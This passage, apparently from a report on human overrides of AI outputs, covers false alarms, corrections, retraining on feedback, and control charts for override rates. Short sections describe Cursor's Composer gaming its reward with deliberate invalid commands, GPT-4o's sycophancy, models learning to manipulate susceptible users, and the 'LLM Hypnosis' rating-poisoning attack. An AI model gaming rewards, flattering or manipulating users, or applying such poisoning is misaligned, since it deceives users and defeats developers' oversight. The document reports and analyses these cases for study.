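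The Inspector General also found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes racial bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Examining the software can't settle that question, because alerting the authorities was the principal's decision.

The school system responded mostly with training. It retrained administrators and police partners in November 2025, added reminders about the alerts to its annual safety training, and agreed to adopt the Inspector General's recommendations, which included training twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. Training is a fairly weak remedy because someone who believes that a pupil outside her school has a gun may not remember the procedure. She would probably notice a large "cancelled" on the picture.

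In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved. Both may be true, but nobody seems to have been responsible for making sure the cancellation reached everyone who might act on the alert. After the lawsuit, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The students want the court to stop the schools using the system until training and protocols improve. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that every school in the district still used it as of November 2026.

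### Tracing what was built on a wrong output

The claims office can find everything affected by the refusal of the ceiling claim only if it has given the output an identifier. Each letter, data export and later decision that uses the output should include that identifier. A search on Thursday would then return the letter to the homeowner, the neighbour's refusal, perhaps an entry in a claims register that other insurers consult, and a file sent to the provider.

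Copies are simplest to correct when they are links, because the office can change the linked page. For a letter or a PDF, the office has to send a replacement that identifies the document it replaces. The office should keep the wrong output in a restricted log, marked as wrong, because an appeal may depend on what the system recommended.

Someone should decide the neighbour's claim again without the entry "gradual" in the file. Reversing the refusal automatically would be a mistake, because her policy may exclude the damage for another reason. If the outcome changes, the office has to search for anything that relied on the refusal, such as a higher premium, and continue until it finds no more decisions that depend on the error.

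The office has to tell other organisations what was wrong and what replaces it, and should ask them to confirm that they have acted. At Kenwood, the principal missed the notice. The office should also ask each recipient whether it passed the output on. If another insurer has already used the register to refuse the homeowner a policy, correcting the entry will not get him one, because only that insurer can reconsider his application.

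The provider should correct the label in its training data and record which model versions were trained on the wrong one. The correction does not affect models that have already been trained. One bad example among 100,000 will hardly matter, so the provider can wait for the next scheduled training, but hundreds of the same type could teach the model the error and would justify retraining sooner.

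An error that affects a class of claims takes much more work to trace. If the fault with photographed documents began with version 4.2 in early March and the office discovers it in early June, about 450 claims need checking, which would take 68 hours at nine minutes each. The office should check the refusals first, because those homeowners may still be waiting for money, and then the claims it paid.

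### The right to rectification under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of this work a legal duty. Article 16 gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them "without undue delay", and to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed, which here would normally be the claims office.

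Article 19 requires the controller to communicate the correction to each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must also tell the person who those recipients are if he asks. So if the homeowner has "gradual" changed to "burst pipe", the office has to notify the claims register. Article 18 lets him restrict the use of the data while the office checks a disputed entry, which works much like a provisional flag.

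These articles do not directly require anyone to remake a decision that relied on the wrong data. A recipient has its own duty to keep data accurate, but the homeowner may have to ask it to reconsider the decision. A separate EU directive for police forces and other law enforcement bodies goes further, obliging member states to require by law that recipients also correct the data they hold. Neither law applied at Kenwood.

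What counts as an inaccurate AI output is less clear. The date of a burst pipe is right or wrong, but a score of 0.91 is an estimate, which can be accurate even if the less likely outcome occurs. According to guidance on profiling from the EU's data protection authorities, the right to rectification covers scores and categories as well as the data behind them. In the guidance's example, a computer places a person in a group at high risk of heart disease. He may never become ill, yet the statement about his risk can still be statistically correct. The guidance suggests that he could add a statement with further information, such as a more advanced medical assessment.

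Accuracy also depends on what the data is for. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers and an examiner's comments are personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, because those answers accurately record what the candidate knew at the time. A claims office could argue that its log accurately records the system's recommendation. That argument seems right for the log, but it would be a poor reason to leave "gradual" in a field that other people treat as the cause of the damage.

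The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in 2024 because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the error. If a trained model contains personal data, Article 16 might require the developer to change the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, so the right would apply only to their outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that whether a model contains personal data depends on the individual model.

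### Turnitin's asterisk

Teachers use Turnitin's software to estimate how much of a student's text an AI system wrote. The company found more false positives when the estimate was below 20%, and in 2023 it began putting an asterisk next to those estimates. Since July 2024 it has shown only the asterisk for estimates from 1% to 19%, with no number or highlighted passages.

Turnitin sets this flag for a whole range of scores, and every teacher sees it. The flag lasts until Turnitin changes the threshold. The early version showed scores such as "14%*" and left teachers to decide how much to trust them, so a suspicious teacher could ignore the asterisk. The current version withholds the number, which protects students better but also hides some correct detections.

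With a fixed cutoff, a rise in a student's estimate from 19% to 20% replaces the asterisk with a number and highlighted sentences, although the evidence has hardly changed. A score without an asterisk is still an estimate, though teachers may assume it is sound. A university that disciplines students should look for other evidence whatever the score.

### Apple's news summaries

In autumn 2024 Apple introduced a feature on recent iPhones that condenses several notifications into a line or two. The summaries appeared beside the icon of the app that sent the notifications, and only a small symbol showed that Apple's software had written them.

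In November, a summary turned a *New York Times* report about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into news of his arrest. In December, soon after the feature reached Britain, the BBC complained about a summary of its notifications falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. In early January 2025, another summary of BBC notifications named Luke Littler world darts champion before he had played the final. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature.

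Apple first promised a software update that would make it clearer when its software had written the text. Ten days later, in a test version of its next update, it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. The update reached the public at the end of January. News summaries came back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to have them, and when they make that choice, Apple warns them that summarising may change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information.

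The BBC knew within hours that a headline was false but could not cancel the summary on people's phones. It could publish its own correction, but that might not reach the same people. Apple's measures all applied to whole classes of summaries rather than to individual false ones. Readers can tell from the italics who wrote a summary, but not whether it is true. Switching off news summaries prevented further errors but also removed the accurate summaries. The warning in iOS 26 appears when the user turns the feature on, possibly months before a false headline appears, and she may well have forgotten it by then.

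### Experiments on warnings and uncertainty marks

In their 2025 paper *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people difficult reasoning and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some received advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve people's ability to tell when to rely on it. Reviewers in a claims office that used these measures might catch more errors but also override more correct recommendations.

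Marks that point to a particular weakness have worked better. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to choose between cars using a search tool based on a language model, which sometimes gave wrong figures. Colour-coding the figures by the model's confidence helped people notice the wrong ones. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. At Kenwood, where the false alarm allegedly had a rating of 90%, colour-coding would have made it look more convincing.

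The wording matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models were right, particularly when the explanations were long. Matching the wording to the model's actual confidence narrowed the gap.

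These were short online experiments, mostly with people who had little at stake. Evidence from medicine suggests that a claims reviewer who sees the same warning 50 times a day would soon pay less attention to it. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their software with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. That study was observational, so difficult visits may explain part of the decline.

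A blanket disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" loses its effect partly through repetition and partly because it appears on every recommendation, so it gives a reviewer no reason to check one claim more carefully than another. In the claims office, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, she would have to check 20 claims on average to find one error. Spending an extra minute on each of the month's 10,000 recommendations would take 167 hours. Suppose instead that the office flags only the 150 claims with photographed documents, and that 60 of those recommendations are wrong. Spending ten extra minutes on each would take 25 hours, and she would find an error in two out of five.

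However, flagging only some outputs can mislead people about the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without a warning, which they called the implied truth effect. The claims office could reduce this effect by displaying "not checked" on claims that nobody has examined, so that reviewers don't mistake a missing flag for approval.

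## Learning from overrides

By Friday the claims office may have paid the homeowner, replaced his refusal letter and reopened the neighbour's claim. But version 4.2 will still misread the next invoice photographed with a phone. To stop the error recurring, somebody has to change the system, and the options range from correcting one entry to retraining the model.

### From correcting an entry to retraining

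| Change | Overrides that justify it | Example | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an input | One file contains a wrong or missing entry | Change "gradual" to "burst pipe" and run the claim again | The reviewer |
| Add a rule | Many overrides share a cause that software can detect | Block a refusal until the reviewer has opened every photographed document | The office |
| Change a threshold | Overrides of doubtful outputs mostly go one way, and managers agree with the reviewers about which error is worse | Recommend refusal only when the score is above 0.8 | The office, if the provider lets it |
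| Change the prompt or the reference documents | The system applies a reading of the policy that the office has rejected | Add a ruling that "gradual" covers only leaks the owner could have noticed | The office or the provider |
| Add a test case | Adjudication has confirmed the override | Save the ceiling claim with its photographed invoice and the right answer | Either |
| Retrain | Many confirmed overrides reveal an error that nobody can write down as a rule | Teach the model to tell fresh stains from slow damp | Usually the provider |

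The office should normally pick the smallest change that removes the error, since a small change affects fewer claims and is easier to undo. Some overrides justify no change. For example, if a homeowner phones with a document that was never in the file, the system could not have used it.

Herrmann distinguishes interventions, which end with the case or after a set time, from reconfigurations, which last. Testing a change on old cases helps a user move from an intervention to a reconfiguration. His plant operator could raise the level of pressure fluctuation at which the software warns of a failing pump, then check whether it would still have given earlier warnings that proved correct. Herrmann also suggests that when a user rejects a result, the software could prompt the user to specify which change to the data or rules would have made it acceptable. In the claims office this would produce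 useful proposals, but a reviewer with nine minutes per claim shouldn't be able to change a rule for everyone on the spot.

Changing the threshold suits disagreements about which errors are worse. Suppose the managers decide that wrongly refusing a claim is four times as bad as wrongly paying one. If *p* is the probability that the policy excludes the damage, refusing has an expected harm of 4(1 − *p*) and paying has an expected harm of *p*. Refusing is less harmful only when *p* is above 0.8. This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of refusals scored at 0.8 are correct. A threshold of 0.8 also would not have changed the decision on the ceiling claim, which the system recommended refusing with a score of 0.91.

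A prompt is the set of written instructions that a language model reads before each task. Changing a prompt is easy, but it can alter the answer to any claim, including those the system used to get right. The office should run its saved test cases after every change. A language model can also give different answers to the same file, so each test case needs several runs. The tests can show that version 4.3 has brought back a fault the provider fixed in version 4.2, but they don't improve the system by themselves.

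### Why raw overrides make poor training data

The easiest way to retrain the system would be to treat last month's 10,000 final decisions as the correct answers. In the earlier example, the system got 500 of those claims wrong, and the reviewers corrected 300 of these errors but introduced 380 new ones, so 580 of the final decisions were wrong.

The 380 mistaken overrides would enter the training data as correct answers. So would the 200 errors that reviewers approved, because the log doesn't show whether a reviewer checked an output carefully before approving it. Together they make 580 wrong labels, or 5.8%. A new model that reproduced these decisions perfectly would be wrong more often than the old one, which was wrong 5% of the time.

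Training on the overrides alone would be worse, since 56% of them are mistaken. It would also leave out the 9,320 approved claims, which include most of the claims the previous model got right.

The damage may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because a model trained on many examples can average out random mistakes, though not mistakes that follow a pattern. If tired reviewers approve refusals without opening the attachments, their approvals will keep training the model to refuse such claims.

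Another problem is that the training data contains only reviewed cases. The claims office reviews everything, but many organisations save time by reviewing only outputs with low confidence scores. If this office reviewed only outputs below 0.8, it would have missed the ceiling claim, and the model would learn nothing about confident errors from the office's corrections. Even when reviewers see every case, selective labels cause a similar gap because nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

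A model retrained on overrides can pick up one reviewer's habits. Suppose nine reviewers make 50 overrides each and the tenth makes 230, about a third of the total. If she treats every leak of more than two weeks as gradual damage, the retrained model may recommend the same classification to all ten reviewers. Some will approve it out of automation bias, and it will look in next month's log as if the whole office agrees with her.

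### Cleaning the data and testing the new version

Adjudication removes most of the mistaken overrides. With the specialist from the earlier example, who is right in 90% of disputes, the month's wrong labels fall from 580 to 268, or 2.7% of all labels. In principle, labels this accurate can teach a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

Three-quarters of the remaining wrong labels are now among the approvals, where no dispute will reveal them, so the office has to look for them with a blind second review of a random sample. A sample of 1,000 of the 9,320 approvals would contain about 21 errors.

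When the office adds this sample to the disputes for training, it should count each sampled approval 9.32 times, because each one stands for that many approvals in the month's work. The combined set then represents 10,000 claims and about 500 errors again. Without the weights, it would make the system look almost four times as error-prone as it is, because the system got 321 of the set's 1,680 claims wrong, or 19%. An office that reviews only doubtful outputs could use the same method if it also reviewed a small random sample of the confident ones.

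Weighting can also account for differences in reviewers' accuracy. When several people answer the same yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. The 90% reviewer therefore slightly outweighs five 60% reviewers who all disagree with her.

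Estimating *p* is difficult. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no answer key. They demonstrated it on anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The method starts from the majority answer for each case, estimates each person's accuracy against those answers, recalculates the answers giving more weight to the more accurate people, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. It requires several people to judge the same cases, and it fails if they share a mistake, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In a claims office where everybody misreads the word "gradual" in the same way, it would rate everybody highly.

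Before release, the provider should hold back the most recent month's cases from training and test the new version on them. This largely keeps related claims from being divided between the training and test sets. With a random split, the ceiling claim could end up in the training set and the downstairs neighbour's in the test set, and the model would then do well on a flood it had already seen. The correct answers for the test should also come from adjudication, since a test based on the tenth reviewer's decisions would reward the model for copying her.

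The office should test the old and new versions on the same held-back claims. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims the old version gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, because it fixed 25 errors and introduced 15. That is a fifth fewer errors, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would still occur about 15% of the time. The office should also read the 15 new errors. If most of them are wrongful refusals of homeowners who write in a second language, it might reasonably keep the old version.

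### Packing workers who chose bigger boxes

Some organisations have learned from overrides without assuming that the people who made them were right. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. In warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, so that each box is filled as tightly as possible. Workers depart from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box, which takes extra time.

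The researchers proposed two reasons. Sometimes workers have information that the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. Other times they can't or don't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, for example because an order contains many items or oddly shaped ones. A tight arrangement may be possible in theory but take too long to achieve by hand.

Their new algorithm uses machine learning to predict which packages workers will move to a larger box, and prescribes the larger box from the start. For two weeks in August and September 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, workers moved 23.8% to a larger box, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and the average packing time was 4.5% lower.

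This is strong evidence because assignment was random and the outcome was packing time, which the company wants to reduce for its own sake. A fall in overrides would have proved little by itself, since an algorithm that always prescribed the largest box would leave workers no larger one to switch to. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), a news item from one of the researchers' universities, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year even though larger boxes cost more.

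The gain applies only to the targeted packages, and most of the switching continued. The approach also depends on overrides being fairly harmless. If a warehouse wrongly anticipates a worker's choice, it loses some cardboard. But if a claims system recommended payment wherever it expected a reviewer to overturn a refusal, it would build her mistakes into its advice. The office could safely apply the lesson about complexity. If reviewers keep rejecting payments that the system splits into 14 items, a simpler layout might help more than a new model.

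A company can also predict which overrides will turn out badly. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, where staff could propose prices to replace those set by an algorithm. The researchers used a forecast to identify proposals likely to do worse than others, then blocked those proposals for one group of products but not for another. Comparing the two groups shows what happens without the override, which the company's ordinary records cannot show.

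### A coding assistant trained on acceptances

Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes how it turns these choices into training data.

In the account's example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts its suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if it makes none. If she accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward of a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so training favours making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Because the data has to come from the current version of the model, the company releases new versions throughout the day and collects reactions to each.

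Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model had mainly stopped making suggestions they would have rejected. That helps programmers who find interruptions annoying, but it isn't evidence of better code, because accepting a line with a security flaw rewards the model as much as accepting a sound one.

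In 2026, Cursor described how its coding agent, Composer, exploited gaps in such a reward during similar training. The training discarded attempts that ended in an invalid command to another program, so the model began producing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also asked more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor says it corrected the reward. No outside researchers have checked either account, and companies have an interest in presenting their training as effective.

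### The US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes are in the country unlawfully, then decides whether to detain them while their cases proceed. Since 2012, it has used an automated tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to advise on this decision. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the tool's scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit.

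The tool rated each person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high. It combined these ratings to produce one of four results: release, detention with the possibility of bond, detention without bond, or no recommendation, which left the choice to a supervisor. An officer recorded whether he agreed and gave reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor made the final decision. The tool's designers in the Obama administration hoped it would reduce unnecessary detention.

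Supervisors overrode almost 22% of the decisions made by ICE's risk-scoring tool in its first year, according to government figures reported by Boing Boing (2018). In January 2014, ICE headquarters issued a memo announcing changes to bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were making. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) found that the memo gave fewer supervisor overrides as the intended outcome. ICE put more weight on criminal records, so that fewer people scored as low risk, and reduced the combinations of scores that led to a recommendation of release or bond. The override rate fell to 7.6%.

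ICE had changed the tool to match its staff without checking whether the staff were right, but an analyst watching only that rate would have seen a great improvement. ICE could have gathered some evidence by tracking how many of the people supervisors released missed hearings or committed crimes, although, because of selective labels, it could not have observed what the detained people would have done if released.

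Some overrides were probably sound. For example, the tool did not account for threats to national security, a gap officials acknowledged from the start. But ICE had told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with their local office's detention policy. An override could therefore mean that someone was dangerous or only that the office usually detained people like him. Adjusting the national tool to fit such overrides built local detention practices into its risk scores.

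The overrides also depended on circumstances unrelated to the case. Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. As the 2016 presidential election approached, officers' overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the scoring had not changed. Their union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September. Officers disagreed with 26% of low-risk ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but with 53% two days after the announcement. Another table in the same working paper implies a much lower average for those weeks, so the exact size of the jump is less certain than the jump itself. A model retrained on that week's overrides would have learned from the officers' mood at the time.

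Accommodating the officers did not satisfy them either. In the version used after the 2012 election, they disagreed with 32.6% of low-risk ratings and 17.8% of high-risk ones. In the version used before the 2016 election, they still disagreed with 20.3% of low-risk ratings but only 1.7% of high-risk ones. The published version of *The Human Factor* uses historical evidence to argue that wider gaps between these two rates led to harsher scoring in later versions of the tool.

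Some changes to the tool came from government policy rather than from the officers. In February 2015, ICE replaced most measures of a person's likelihood of absconding, such as ties to the community, with measures of how recently the person had entered the country, to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities. The same update stopped counting minor traffic offences as a danger to the public, which made the tool more lenient in that respect.

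In 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. ICE said this aligned the tool with an executive order by President Trump, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their "risk assessment" system to recommend detention*. Years of adjustments had already made release a rarer recommendation, but the last step followed from a political decision. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes an ICE spokesman who pointed out that the tool could still recommend bond or leave the decision to an officer. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over detention in New York, reported by The Intercept (2020), argued that if officers were really judging each case, releases there should have risen after 2017, because more of the people arrested met the criteria.

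### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

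A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer training favors. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favor it instead.

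Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

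The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training signal also rewarded. A model that had learned to please would therefore do well. The testers were the only independent check, and nobody had decided in advance how much weight to give their unease.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to limit the harm. This was the quickest change to make, but it could only mitigate behaviour that came from training. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

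OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the test scores are good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try certain updates earlier, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

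These changes are sensible but leave a good deal to judgement. OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object or who weighs their objections against a commercial deadline. Its explanation of the cause is also tentative, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It did follow through on measuring flattery, reporting results in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025.

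### How far user feedback can be trusted

Research supports OpenAI's suspicion that ratings favour agreeable answers. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people discussed personal conflicts with an AI system. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira and colleagues, shows mathematically that optimising a model for reward tends to make it endorse the user's belief more often if answers that do so earn a higher average reward than answers that don't.

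Written comments contain more information than a click, but they aren't reliably useful for training either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, 2025) examines the messages in which people react to a chatbot's previous answer. Training on the content of these reactions improved answers to short, simple questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended on how well the user had phrased the original request, and a complaint about a bad answer may be due more to a muddled question than to a fault in the chatbot.

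Training can even teach a model to treat users differently depending on how easily it can win their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Models may find it harder to identify such people among real users, but a provider that tested such a model on a small random group might well see nothing wrong.

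Users can also manipulate the model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Almog Hilel and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only an ordinary account with rating buttons. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and one with, say, an invented fact, and gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. After training on those ratings, the model became more likely to repeat the falsehood to people who had never seen the attacker's prompt. The researchers also used the method to make the model produce false financial news and insecure code.

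The claims office is better protected from misleading feedback while all of it comes from ten reviewers the office knows. If homeowners could rate decisions too, most would presumably rate payouts highly, and a fraudster could submit several small claims and use the ratings to train the system to accept a certain style of invoice. The office could still use the ratings to help choose which refusals to check, but it should keep them out of the training data until someone has reviewed the claims.

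## When repeated disagreement should trigger a review of the model

Corrections can improve a system only after someone has worked out what is wrong with it. A rise in overrides may be the first sign of a fault, so an organisation needs to decide in advance how much disagreement should trigger an investigation.

### Banking rules on overrides

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, and their staff sometimes overrule the results. In 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing the risks of such models. A third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. It described a high override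 rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, as "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

These two conditions detect different problems. In the earlier example, claims reviewers made 160 overrides a month because the system had missed evidence. That is only 1.6% of all claims, so the override rate would look unremarkable, but those overrides corrected 144 errors and introduced 16, which is a good reason to find out why the system misses evidence. American probation officers raised the risk level of thousands of people convicted of sex offences, and their levels predicted new arrests less accurately than the form's. The large number of overrides there was a reason to review the override policy.

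The regulators went further and treated any override as a sign that the model has limitations or is not working as intended. That is too strong, since 56% of the claims office's overrides are mistaken. The regulators also advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well as from within it, because users are less likely to question an output that benefits them. For instance, a loan officer who earns a commission has little reason to report that the model approves too many loans.

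In April 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides, but it keeps general advice on monitoring models and adjusting or redeveloping those that perform badly. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence) because these are new and changing quickly. It creates no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

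The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still contain a stricter rule for banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. When a model produces the ratings, these banks must monitor cases where someone overrode the rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. They must also identify who approves overrides and track the performance of overrides separately. Monitoring altered inputs is useful because a claims reviewer who types in the plumber's invoice and reruns the system leaves no override in the log. But the rule sets no maximum override rate, so each bank has to decide what counts as high.

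### A limit on the override rate

Suppose the claims office's override rate has been steady at 6.8%, and a new version of the system then makes twice as many errors. If reviewers still override 60% of wrong recommendations and 4% of correct ones, they will override 600 of the month's 1,000 wrong recommendations and 360 of the 9,000 correct ones. The override rate will rise to 9.6%.

The office has to distinguish a rise like this from chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, a tool from manufacturing that plots a figure over time between limits for its normal variation. For *n* claims and a normal override rate *p*, a common upper limit is three standard deviations above *p*:

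Upper limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An office that reviews 500 claims a week would have an upper limit of 10.2%. The new rate of 9.6% is below that, so chance would push the weekly figure over the limit only about one week in three. The claims office reviews 2,500 a week, which lowers its limit to 8.3%, so it would almost certainly get an alarm in the first week.

With limits three standard deviations above and below the normal rate, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 weeks. Limits at two standard deviations would give earlier warnings, but also a false alarm about every 22 weeks. After a few of those, managers may stop taking the alarms seriously.

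The override rate can rise because the mix of claims has changed, even if the system is no worse than before. Suppose 10% of claims normally involve burst pipes, and reviewers override 20% of the recommendations on those claims but only 5.3% on the others. If burst pipes rise to 30% of claims after a hard frost, the overall override rate rises from 6.8% to 9.7%. To avoid a false alarm, the office can compare each week's overrides with the number it would expect from that week's mix of claims.

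The normal rate should come from a period in which the office has checked that the system was working acceptably. For example, *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) calculated normal rates of poor health in newborns from four years of hospital data and used them to monitor the fifth. If the claims office's software recalculated the normal rate every month, a slow rise in overrides would keep raising the limit.

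### Adding up small changes

A chart that treats each week separately is slow to detect a small, lasting change. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations rises from 5% to 5.9%, which adds 90 errors a month and raises the override rate from 6.8% to 7.3%. For the claims office, this is a shift of one standard deviation. According to figures from JMP, a maker of statistical software, a three-standard-deviation chart needs 44 samples on average to detect a shift of that size, which takes ten months at one sample a week.

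A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM chart, needs about ten weeks because it adds up small deviations. Each week, the office calculates how many standard deviations the override rate is above normal (*z*), subtracts an allowance (*k*) and adds the result to a running total (*S*) that cannot fall below zero:

New *S* = max(0, old *S* + *z* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. In the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best allowance, *k*, is half the shift the chart is meant to detect. In this example, *k* is therefore 0.5, and *h* is 5. One standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points.

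| Week | Override rate | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 7.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 7.5% | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 7.6% | 1.6 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the 8.3% limit of the simpler chart, but the total passes 5 in week 8.

The choice of *h* is a compromise between delay and false alarms. If the office also keeps a second total to detect falls in the override rate, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 465 weeks. Lowering *h* to 4 would reduce the average delay from ten weeks to about eight, but would produce a false alarm about once every 168 weeks.

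The cumulative sum's extra arithmetic brings little benefit when the change is large. In the office with 500 claims a week, the override rate shifts by 2.5 standard deviations if errors double. According to JMP, the simpler chart takes an average of 3.2 samples to detect a shift of that size, and the cumulative sum takes 3.1.

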